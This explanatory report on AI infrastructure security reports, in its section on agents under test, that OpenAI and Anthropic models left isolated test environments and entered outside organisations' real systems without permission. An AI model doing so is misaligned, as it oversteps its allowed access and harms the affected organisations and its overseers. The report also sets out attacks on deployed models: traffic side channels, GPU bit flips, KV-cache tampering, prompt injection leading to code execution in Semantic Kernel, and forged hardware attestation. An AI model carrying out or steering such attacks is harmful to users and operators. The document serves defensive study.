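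An eavesdropper on the network needs no account with the service. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, as the model produces them. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words but not their length, because each encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Anyone who can see the traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record the size and timing of every message.

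*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version to the target model 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions and recorded the encrypted answers. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic and tested them on 20 versions held back from training. They repeated this for 28 models.

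For 17 of the models, the researchers projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The test included too few conversations to establish this. When a classifier raises no false alarms in *n* unrelated conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by the usual 95% limit. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated conversations, there could be up to 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with an average of 0.2 correct ones. At that rate, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct.

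For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the projection changes sharply with the share of target conversations an eavesdropper tries to find. At 5%, there would be no false alarms, but at 10%, only 2.3% of the alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these figures. The classifiers clearly pick up the topic, and an eavesdropper could gain confidence by watching the same person over many conversations, but reliable surveillance of a whole population remains unproven.

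The researchers tested three defences and scored the attack against each on a scale that combines accuracy and completeness, where 100% is a perfect score for the attacker.

| Defence | Attacker's score before | Attacker's score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

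These results come from versions of GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked less well than on most models. Grouping tokens worked much better on several other models. Sending fake messages keeps answers fast but doubles or triples the traffic.

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. In a blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft states that adding random text reduced the threat on its Azure service to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. Microsoft advises worried users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN or choose a service that sends the whole answer at once.

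Techniques that speed up models can also create patterns in their traffic. In speculative decoding, a faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The system sends correct guesses together, so the size of each message reveals how many were right. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) quotes results for four such techniques. Even when the model was set to vary its answers, attackers achieved 24% to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing.

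### Where the attacker has to be

| Side channel | What the attacker needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover GPU memory | A program on the same GPU | Most of a model's answer |
| Prompt-cache timing | An account that shares the victim's cache | Whether someone sent a known text, or short details in a known template |
| Competition in the scheduler | An account that shares the victim's cache and server | Whether someone sent a known text |
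| Encrypted traffic | A view of the victim's network | The topic of a conversation |

The leaks that reveal the most text require the closest access. Whisper Leak reveals the least, only the topic of a conversation, but any internet provider could carry it out, whichever GPU or cloud the customer chooses. Exposing the topic alone may endanger a journalist or dissident.

All these results come from researchers' experiments. The absence of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because an eavesdropper leaves no trace on the provider's systems, and GPUs don't log reads of leftover memory. An attacker's guesses at a cached prompt do appear in the provider's logs, but they look like ordinary requests from a paying customer.

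### Correct GPU programs, wrong user's data

Data can also cross between users inside the GPU after an attacker has broken into the inference server. The GPU runs only its normal programs, so the leak is as hard to detect there as a side channel, though it isn't one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Here is a GIFT*, using a version of vLLM with a known flaw that let an attacker run code.

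vLLM keeps a table that shows which blocks of the KV cache belong to each request. The researchers changed the function that looks up this table so that it always returned the first request's blocks. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves to the model at the same time. Both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!", because the GPU had used Alice's data to answer Bob.

Ordinary bugs can also leak data. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching error showed some users the titles of other people's chats.

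GIFT, the researchers' defence, moves control of the GPU from the inference server to a small monitor in a separate virtual machine. The user's device encrypts each prompt with a key it shares only with the monitor. The server can still schedule requests, but it handles only encrypted text. The monitor decrypts the text just before sending it to the GPU and records who owns each region of GPU memory.

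Before a GPU program runs, the monitor checks a rule that describes how data moves through that program. It allows a program to combine the model's weights with Alice's data, and the result belongs to Alice. It blocks any program that would combine her data with Bob's. The monitor also encrypts each answer with its owner's key, so if a server sent Alice's answer to Bob, he couldn't read it.

GIFT reduced the number of requests that vLLM could handle by up to 4.1%. A version that also uses hardware encryption, to protect data from the cloud provider, reduced it by up to 10.7% when combined with speculative decoding. The slowdown is small because the monitor checks the next program while the GPU is running the previous one. But developers have to work out the rules partly by hand, and they can't fully analyse GPU programs whose source code is unavailable.

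Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, so GIFT would not stop an eavesdropper from measuring encrypted traffic. GIFT also relies on NVIDIA's CUDA software and driver, which they describe as relatively stable, with no public CVEs for CUDA in the past decade. The 98 driver flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in September 2026 make that reliance harder to justify.

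## Changing a model from beneath, and reaching the machine from a prompt

An attacker who can write to a machine's memory can change a model's answers as well as read them, even if nothing is wrong with the prompt, the filters or the user's permissions. Attacks can also go in the other direction. Some AI products let a model run code or operate other software, and a prompt may then be enough to take over the machine.

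### How one flipped bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent *E*, and ten give the fraction *F*. The size of the number is:

2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024)

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 14, because 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping its first bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. Flipping a bit in any other position changes the weight much less.

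| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | About 0.5005 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 32,768 |
| Sign | −0.5 |

Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A model multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so one weight this large can dominate the sum. The error then spreads through the later layers.

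The damage depends on the number format. Many language models use bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, and in that format the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Other models store weights as 8-bit whole numbers. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) notes that flipping the top bit of these weights still causes a large jump. The result, however, stays within a range of 256 values.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues tested the effect on five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The models ran on an A6000 with ECC off, and the attacker shared the card through time-slicing. The attacker had already found four weak bits that flip from 0 to 1. The GPU's memory manager immediately reused any memory a program released, so the attacker could steer the victim's weights onto a weak bit.

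The researchers made 50 attempts per model, with a different weight on the weak bit each time, and reported the largest drop in accuracy. Two of the four weak bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. Flipping either one reduced the models' accuracy from 57–80% to 0.02–0.12%. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. The other two weak bits lined up with the fraction, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

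The worst of 50 attempts overstates the effect of a typical flip, but an attacker can keep trying. With one of the weak bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. Models with 32-bit weights lost little accuracy, because none of the known weak bits lined up with the top exponent bit. The flip affects only the copy of the model in GPU memory, so reloading the weights from disk would repair the model until the next attack.

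Bit flips can have more selective effects. The *GPUBreach* paper by Lin and colleagues mentions research that jailbroke language models with bit flips instead of a specially worded prompt. A prompt filter would do little against this, but an output filter could still catch a harmful answer.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

An operator can detect a changed weight by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and comparing it with the original file's checksum. But GPU memory also holds the programs that use the weights, including cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues took control of the page tables and then disabled a single branch (a point where the program chooses between two paths) in cuBLAS.

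A branch that mattered was hard to find. The researchers counted 5,436 candidates, and 1,000 random attempts over 24 hours found none that damaged every model. They then disabled large blocks of code to see which affected accuracy, and narrowed the search to one branch in under two hours. They used only AlexNet for the search, but the same branch ruined the other four image models from the GPUHammer tests. Accuracy fell to between 0.10% and 0.12%, which the paper's introduction rounds to 0%, and running times changed by less than 7%.

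The researchers call the attack stealthy because the weights would pass a check and users can't inspect the code on the GPU. But the attacked model is right only about once in a thousand times, so an operator who regularly sent it a few pictures with known answers would soon notice the problem.

That test would not catch every attack of this kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JITterFlip*, flipped bits in the host computer's memory without touching the GPU's. To save time, serving software compiles a model's calculations and reuses the compiled versions. Code on the host decides which version to use and sends the work to the GPU. One flipped bit can reverse such a decision. Depending on the bit, either the GPU receives the wrong work and the model produces gibberish, or the software takes a valid but very slow route.

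The researchers carried out both versions with Rowhammer on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the slow version, the models gave exactly the same answers as before but took 97 to 125 times as long, so a two-second reply would take more than three minutes. The attacker must run a program on the same physical machine, and that machine's memory must be vulnerable. The attacker also needs to know the serving software, whose code is public, but doesn't need any information about the model.

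An attacker can also target one user's conversation. Shi and colleagues had to break into vLLM to mix up two users' data. In *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026), one wrong entry in vLLM's table of KV cache blocks was enough to do this. If the entry belongs to the attacker's request, the reply can reveal the victim's text. In one test, an attacker who asked about flu received advice about the victim's lung cancer.

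If the entry belongs to the victim's request, some of the attacker's text replaces the victim's. In one example, a user described crushing chest pain, numbness in the left arm and cold sweats, and the model advised getting medical attention immediately. After the researchers changed one entry, the model linked the pain to food and stress, which only the attacker had mentioned, and no longer treated it as an emergency.

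The researchers repeated this experiment with 248 scenarios based on real patients' messages. They used seven models to answer the questions and five others to judge the answers. Depending on the model and the judge, 5.2% to 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the question. Ratings often differed between judges. For the smallest Llama model, the rate was 5.2% with one judge and 31.9% with another. The study is therefore better evidence that such harm is possible than of how often it would happen.

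The medical tests ran on a GPU, but the researchers changed the table through software. They used real Rowhammer flips only on a desktop computer with a version of vLLM that runs without a GPU. vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026 and proposed a patch that validates the table's entries.

The table below shows what two simple checks would probably find after each kind of change.

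| What the attacker changes | Checksum of the weights | Questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive bit of a weight | Finds it | Find it |
| A branch in cuBLAS | Misses it | Find it |
| A branch in the host's serving code | Misses it | Find gibberish, but miss slow answers |
| An entry in the KV cache table | Misses it | Usually miss it, because it affects only one request |

### Deliberate flips and random errors

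Bits also flip by accident, for example when a high-energy particle strikes a chip. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated such errors in six small language models on an A100 by flipping random bits in the values that GPU programs were working on. One flip caused a crash or a changed answer in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%.

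These figures are close to what independent errors would produce. If each flip has a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.783^8, or about 85.9%.

As the number of flips grew, crashes began to outnumber silent changes to the answer. The frequency of silent changes depended heavily on which bit was flipped. They occurred in less than 1% of runs for most of the lower bits of a 32-bit value, but in up to about 24% for the top exponent bit in some models. In one example, a single flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

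A random error is therefore likely to hit a bit that does little harm, but an attacker can find weak bits in advance and try to place data that is sensitive to errors on them. The errors in this study also affected a value in only one calculation, while a flipped weight affects every answer until someone reloads the model.

Accidental memory errors are relatively rare. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large computing system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. The average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for GPU memory as for the rest of the GPU hardware. This supports the advice to watch the ECC error counters, although a burst of errors may only mean that a card is faulty. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) points out that even rare faults become significant on very large clusters.

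Software bugs can have similar effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, could make the system discard the most likely next token.

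The first bug began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. Its evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The bugs were accidental, but an attacker who caused small, irregular errors could be just as hard to detect.

### From a prompt to the machine

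When an AI agent uses a tool, the model chooses the tool and supplies its inputs, and ordinary software then runs it. If that software doesn't check the inputs adequately, an attacker can use a prompt to run a command.

Microsoft (2026) documented such a flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Its researchers built an agent that searched for hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted this value into a line of Python code that filtered the list of hotels, then ran the line.

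An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model supply code instead of a city, and the framework would run that too. Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this and blocked a list of risky terms, but the researchers got around the list. They used a single prompt to open the calculator on the agent's machine, a harmless way to show that an attacker could run other programs.

The flaw affected agents that used one search feature with its default settings, in Python versions of the framework before 1.39.4. An attacker also needed a way to influence the agent's input. The repaired version allows only a short list of safe operations, such as comparisons. Microsoft advises customers who ran an older version to check whether the agent's machine started any unexpected programs, since the update can't undo an earlier break-in.

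According to Microsoft, the model behaved as designed and the fault lay in the framework and tools. That fault can be fully repaired, though David C thinks prompt injection itself may never be. An attack on Semantic Kernel needed a prompt injection to steer the model and a code injection, much like SQL injection, to run the command. The update addresses the code injection, so an attacker may still be able to make the agent search for a nonsense city, but the search no longer runs the attacker's code.

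Criminals already use prompts in this way, as Wiz saw when attackers made its decoy agents install cryptocurrency miners. Prompt injection could also enable attacks on GPU memory and drivers, which require running a program on the machine, if the agent runs code in a container with a GPU. Work by Microsoft and by Lin and colleagues has shown that the parts of this chain work separately, but neither demonstrated the whole chain.

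### Agents under test that entered real systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. This prompted a review at Anthropic, which disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

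All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Both the models' conduct and the connection contributed to the incidents. The models gained access to real systems without permission, but the same conduct would have stayed inside the test if the connection had not existed.

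The instructions described a restriction that the network didn't enforce. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth. A later search, which started with about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases of similar severity. Checking the test environment's network connections could have revealed the error before a model could act on it.

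### Where the fault is and where the harm appears

Where harm appears is a poor guide to its cause. A patient who receives dangerously mild advice might reasonably blame the model. But if the cause is a changed entry in the server's memory, neither a better prompt nor more training will prevent a recurrence. An unexpected program on a server looks like a conventional break-in, but the attacker may have got in through a sentence in a document that an AI agent read.

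Distinguishing the layers still helps to locate the fault and decide who can fix it. An operator can turn on ECC to repair most flipped weights, although Lin and colleagues later defeated it with GPUThor. vLLM's developers can make their software reject a wrong table entry. A customer using the model through an API can do neither. With Semantic Kernel, the harm was to the machine, but the company that built the agent had to install the update.

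An investigation may therefore need evidence from both layers. Microsoft recommends comparing signs of malicious intent in prompts with signs of unexpected activity on the host. Someone investigating a strange answer would also find it useful to know which server handled the request, which software version it ran and whether its memory had reported errors. An API customer has to ask the provider for these records.

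## Confidential computing and attestation: what hardware can prove about itself

A provider's records are useful only to a customer who trusts the provider. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. It runs a program inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware encrypts the program's data whenever it leaves that area. Neither other tenants nor the provider's administrators should be able to read the data, even with root access to the host.

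Without confidential computing, prompts, answers, the KV cache and the weights lie unencrypted in the host's memory during use (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor and the host's operating system. The processor encrypts the memory of this confidential virtual machine with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel's older SGX protects an enclave, a smaller area within a single program.

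A remote customer can't see whether the protection is on, so a dishonest operator could rent out an ordinary virtual machine and describe it as confidential. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying itself and the software it is running, should expose the deception.

### How a customer checks a rented machine

Suppose a company wants to run its own model on a rented GPU without letting the cloud provider copy the weights. It uploads the weights encrypted and keeps the key until it has checked the machine.

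1. The manufacturer has already put a secret into each processor, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of its software, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes. This is the launch measurement.
3. The company sends a random number and asks for a report. The report contains that number, the launch measurement, the firmware version and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The processor's key, or another key that it vouches for, signs the report.
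4. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked them. It compares the measurement with the one it expects for its software. The random number shows that the report is new.
5. If everything matches, the company encrypts the key to the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine should be able to decrypt it.

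The company's decision depends on the private key staying in the chip. Anyone who obtained it could sign a false report that passed every check.

Linking the report to the right connection is also difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, a version of TLS that includes attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of linking a report to a connection, and none prevented an attack in which the customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

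### Extending the protection to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects only the CPU side of the computer. Bodea, Misono and colleagues explain in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) that the hypervisor can still read the GPU's memory, including the model's weights and results. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode, available on the H100 and B200, prevents this.

The virtual machine initially treats the GPU as untrusted. According to *PAL*M* (2026), it has to obtain a separate report from the GPU about the GPU's start-up code, firmware and confidential mode. The company in the example therefore needs two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Intel and NVIDIA offer a joint service that checks both reports for TDX machines with H100s.

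Once the checks succeed, the system encrypts data and commands sent between the processor and the GPU, and traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead by running each workload with and without protection on the same server, which had eight B200s and an Intel processor.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| A model on one GPU, with optimised software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
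| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Poorly configured software, or long prompts with short answers | 30–40% |

In confidential mode, calculations on the GPU are as fast as in normal mode, but communication is slower. Sending the GPU one piece of work takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, the software sent 181 pieces separately, and the step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. The slower submissions explain about 2.2 milliseconds of the increase. When the software sent all the work as one package, the step took 2.59 milliseconds instead of 2.50. Packaging doesn't help as much with training, in which the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

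Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing security. Their figures suggest that the slowdown is no longer a good reason to run a model without protection. It is harder to judge how well the protection works, because NVIDIA's mode is proprietary and, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes, difficult for outsiders to inspect.

### Attacks on encrypted memory

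In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Everything the processor reads from or writes to that module passes through the board.

The attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's original SGX could protect up to 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted simpler encryption and dropped the checks for changed or outdated data. The new encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted.

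Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that cost less than $50 to interfere with two address lines of DDR4 memory, so that two addresses lead to the same place (Keysight, 2025). An attacker can then capture encrypted data and put it back later or in a different place. The researchers used this to read and change data in SGX enclaves, extract the key that SGX relies on for attestation, and falsify the attestation of AMD virtual machines.

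WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost about $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers obtained an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. They used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and receive its central secret.

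TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted Intel's provisioning key from a fully updated machine. This key certifies the keys that sign both SGX and TDX reports. On an AMD processor, they extracted a program's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the processor's own attestation key.

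The attack on Intel's key worked without breaking the encryption. Each signature uses a secret one-time number, *k*. To save time, the signing program first fills a table with calculated values, then uses successive groups of bits from *k* to choose entries from it. The attacker records each entry's encrypted form, recognises it when the program later reads that entry, and so learns the group of bits used to choose it. With four-bit groups, for example, 64 reads would reveal a 256-bit number.

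Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key *d* from a single signature. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the signed message and *n* is a public constant, then:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

### Why a stolen processor key also exposes the GPU

An attacker with Intel's provisioning key can sign a report for a confidential virtual machine that doesn't exist. In the earlier example, an ordinary computer would send the company this report, containing the measurement the company expected.

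The company would also ask for a report from the GPU. TEE.fail did not steal the GPU's key, but Chuang and colleagues found that they could take a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer and present it as their own. This works because the check that a virtual machine's own GPU is protected is made by the confidential virtual machine itself. If that machine is fake, nothing ties the two reports to the same computer. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection. The company would then send the key to its weights, and the attacker could copy the weights.

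Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key if they find out about it. In November 2025, Intel revoked the key used to forge attestation reports in a TEE.fail demonstration. It warned customers to update their revocation lists, because anyone using an older copy would still accept the forgeries.

### Making the processor read old data

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can forge a TDX report without stealing a key. The attack uses an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that stops selected writes to DDR5 memory. The interposer causes a transmission error so that the memory module discards the write, and then it blocks the error message. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot tell that it is out of date.

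When Intel's trusted firmware creates a page table for a confidential virtual machine, it first fills the table with empty entries. If those writes don't take effect, the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared. As in GPUBreach, control of a page table gives the attacker access to memory elsewhere.

The researchers used this in two ways. First, they started a malicious virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. Second, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which allows the hypervisor to copy its memory. They had to overwrite the setting without knowing the victim's encryption key, so each attempt had a 50% chance of success. At least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). Afterwards they restored the original data, and the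 victim's attestation showed nothing unusual.

TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated the debug attack only in the weaker default mode. The forged measurement works in both modes.

### The operator and the threat model

Chipmakers reply that physical attacks fall outside their threat model, meaning the attacks a product is designed to resist. Intel (2025) issued no CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against changed or replayed data. It recommended the stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5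 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix either, and NVIDIA also excludes advanced physical attacks from its threat model. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so these machines will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

Intel had stated these limits in 2021, before the attacks, and a stranger could not easily carry an interposer into a guarded data centre. But suppliers sell confidential computing as protection "even from the cloud provider itself", as KU Leuven puts it, and the provider controls the host's software, employs the guards and decides who may open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access under a legal order. The reply is therefore fair to customers who fear other tenants or a hacker who has taken over the host, but not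 to those who distrust the operator.

Attestation usually doesn't show who has physical possession of the machine. According to the Ritual employee's post, a TDX report from Google's cloud looks the same as one from a machine in a private basement running the same software, because Google adds no signature showing that the machine is in its data centre. Microsoft's Azure does add one, but its hardware report measures Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's operating system.

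Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs the identity of each processor it controls. This would make it harder for a stranger to pose as a well-guarded cloud, but the tools for it were not ready when the post appeared. Customers would still have to trust the cloud's staff. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks removing the host from the trust boundary is the wrong goal. Glaze thinks the real value of confidential computing is making it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data.

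### Attacks without physical access

Some 2026 attacks fall within the vendors' threat models, and the vendors have issued fixes. *Mior* (2026) describes one that breaks AMD's SEV-SNP through software. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card, all of which an operator normally controls.

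During start-up, AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich redirected these writes to a graphics card. The card returned the right values when the security processor checked them, so start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table stayed empty. The hypervisor could then remove the protections and read or change a confidential virtual machine's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so AMD's hardware signed a false report. They tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135, but think two earlier generations may be vulnerable too.

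Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that a confidential virtual machine (VM) leaves in the processor's cache when the hypervisor makes the VM fail to start. The team recovered a disk-encryption key, although they had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the right place.

AMD lists fixes, dated 12 August 2026, for both attacks. It planned to send server makers the remaining firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A cloud customer depends on the operator to install these updates, which is a problem if the operator is the suspected attacker.

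An attestation report includes the firmware version, so a customer can reject an outdated machine. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker with that secret could sign a report that lists the latest firmware version, whatever firmware the machine was running.

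Confidential virtual machines can also leak data through side channels. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred data from such a machine by observing its use of the cache. AMD says in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that the research reveals no new flaw in its products. Both companies tell developers to write programs whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets. A server that answers faster when a prompt is in its cache goes against this advice, because its memory use depends on what users have sent.

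### What a valid report leaves out

Even in a genuine report from an undamaged machine, the launch measurement only identifies the software and doesn't show whether it is secure. A version of vLLM with a serious flaw produces the same hash every time, so a customer who expects that version will accept it. If an attacker later exploits the flaw over the network, the attacker's code runs inside the protected area, with access to the decrypted data. Sometimes the customer can't check the source code for flaws either. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines as a finished program but, according to the Ritual employee's post, not the source code.

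The measurement also describes the software at launch, so a later change to memory, whether from DDRop or Rowhammer, doesn't alter it. A report doesn't guarantee that the service will stay available either. According to Google's review of TDX, availability is not one of TDX's security objectives, because the host can refuse to run the virtual machine.

Attestation also can't show that a model behaves well. A protected model can still follow a prompt injection, and a protected agent can send data to the wrong place. Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system that runs AI agents inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with an H100. It checks the identity of each model, adapter and agent, but assumes each one behaves as its measurement implies. To control what the agents do, Omega needs a separate component that checks every tool call against a policy and keeps a log that nobody can secretly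 alter.

*PAL*M* proposes attesting properties of a model itself. If such a property were a test score, a signed report could show that the test was run on that model, but not how the model behaves in situations the test left out. *PAL*M* excludes physical attacks, so a forged processor report could undermine its results.

### Measuring how a GPU is used

A regulator might want to know how someone uses a GPU, for example whether a company is secretly training a large model. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that even the H100 has no tamper-proof record of its use, and someone who controls the host can reset or forge its counters. They instead propose inferring a GPU's activity from outside, without trusting its firmware or its owner.

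An inspector's computer sends the GPU a fresh problem at regular intervals, checks the answer and measures how long it took. The researchers tested four kinds of problem:

- a search for a number with a particular hash, which occupies many of the GPU's cores
- a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, which shows whether the GPU worked without interruption
- large matrix multiplications, which use the same specialised circuits as AI models
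- a test of whether data is in the GPU's own memory or somewhere slower

If the GPU is busy with other work, it should answer more slowly. The inspector sets a minimum rate, λ, and accepts the result if the average time per answer is no more than 1/λ. If the minimum is one answer every two seconds, an average of 1.9 seconds would pass but 2.2 would not.

Chance especially affects the hash search. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* guesses on average, but solving times typically vary by about as much as the average. Averaging *R* rounds reduces the relative error to 1/√*R*. For a 10% slowdown to be twice the typical error, the inspector needs an error of 5%, which takes 400 rounds. At two seconds each, that is more than 13 minutes, during which the GPU has less capacity for its real work. The researchers acknowledge that such searches also use a lot of power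 and produce heat, and suggest matrix multiplication as a more efficient test.

Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as rough indicators, not proof. A slow answer suggests that something else was using the GPU, but the inspector can't tell whether it was training a model or serving customers. A fast answer shows only that the GPU was available at that moment. A model could still be training on another GPU that the inspector doesn't know about. The method could help an inspector decide where to look more closely, but it cannot establish by itself whether someone has broken a rule on the use of computing power.

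Measurement can also conflict with confidentiality, because any method that let an inspector tell exactly what a GPU was doing would be a side channel. NVIDIA's protected mode restricts precise timers and turns off detailed profiling so that they can't reveal a customer's data. Monfared and colleagues also say that monitoring must not expose model designs, training data or application code.

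## Has the attack surface moved? The claim tested

The claim that attacks on AI are moving to lower layers combines three claims: that researchers publish more about infrastructure, that attackers target it more, and that attacks on it matter more than attacks through prompts. Each needs its own evidence, because attackers use only a few of the flaws that researchers publish, and a common attack may do little damage.

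### What the CVE counts show

GPUs and AI hardware accounted for just over half of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025 in Trend Micro's survey. That seems to support the claim about research, but an eight-year total can't show a change of direction, so the figures for the last two years are more useful.

| Category | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and AI hardware | About 750 | About 910 | 21.6% |
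| Language-model tools and applications | 419 | 756 | 80.4% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | About 320 | About 480 | 52.2% |
| Model serving and validation | About 200 | About 350 | 76.1% |
| AI agents | 74 | 263 | 255.4% |
| MCP servers | 0 | 95 | – |
| All AI-related CVEs | 1,583 | 2,130 | 34.6% |

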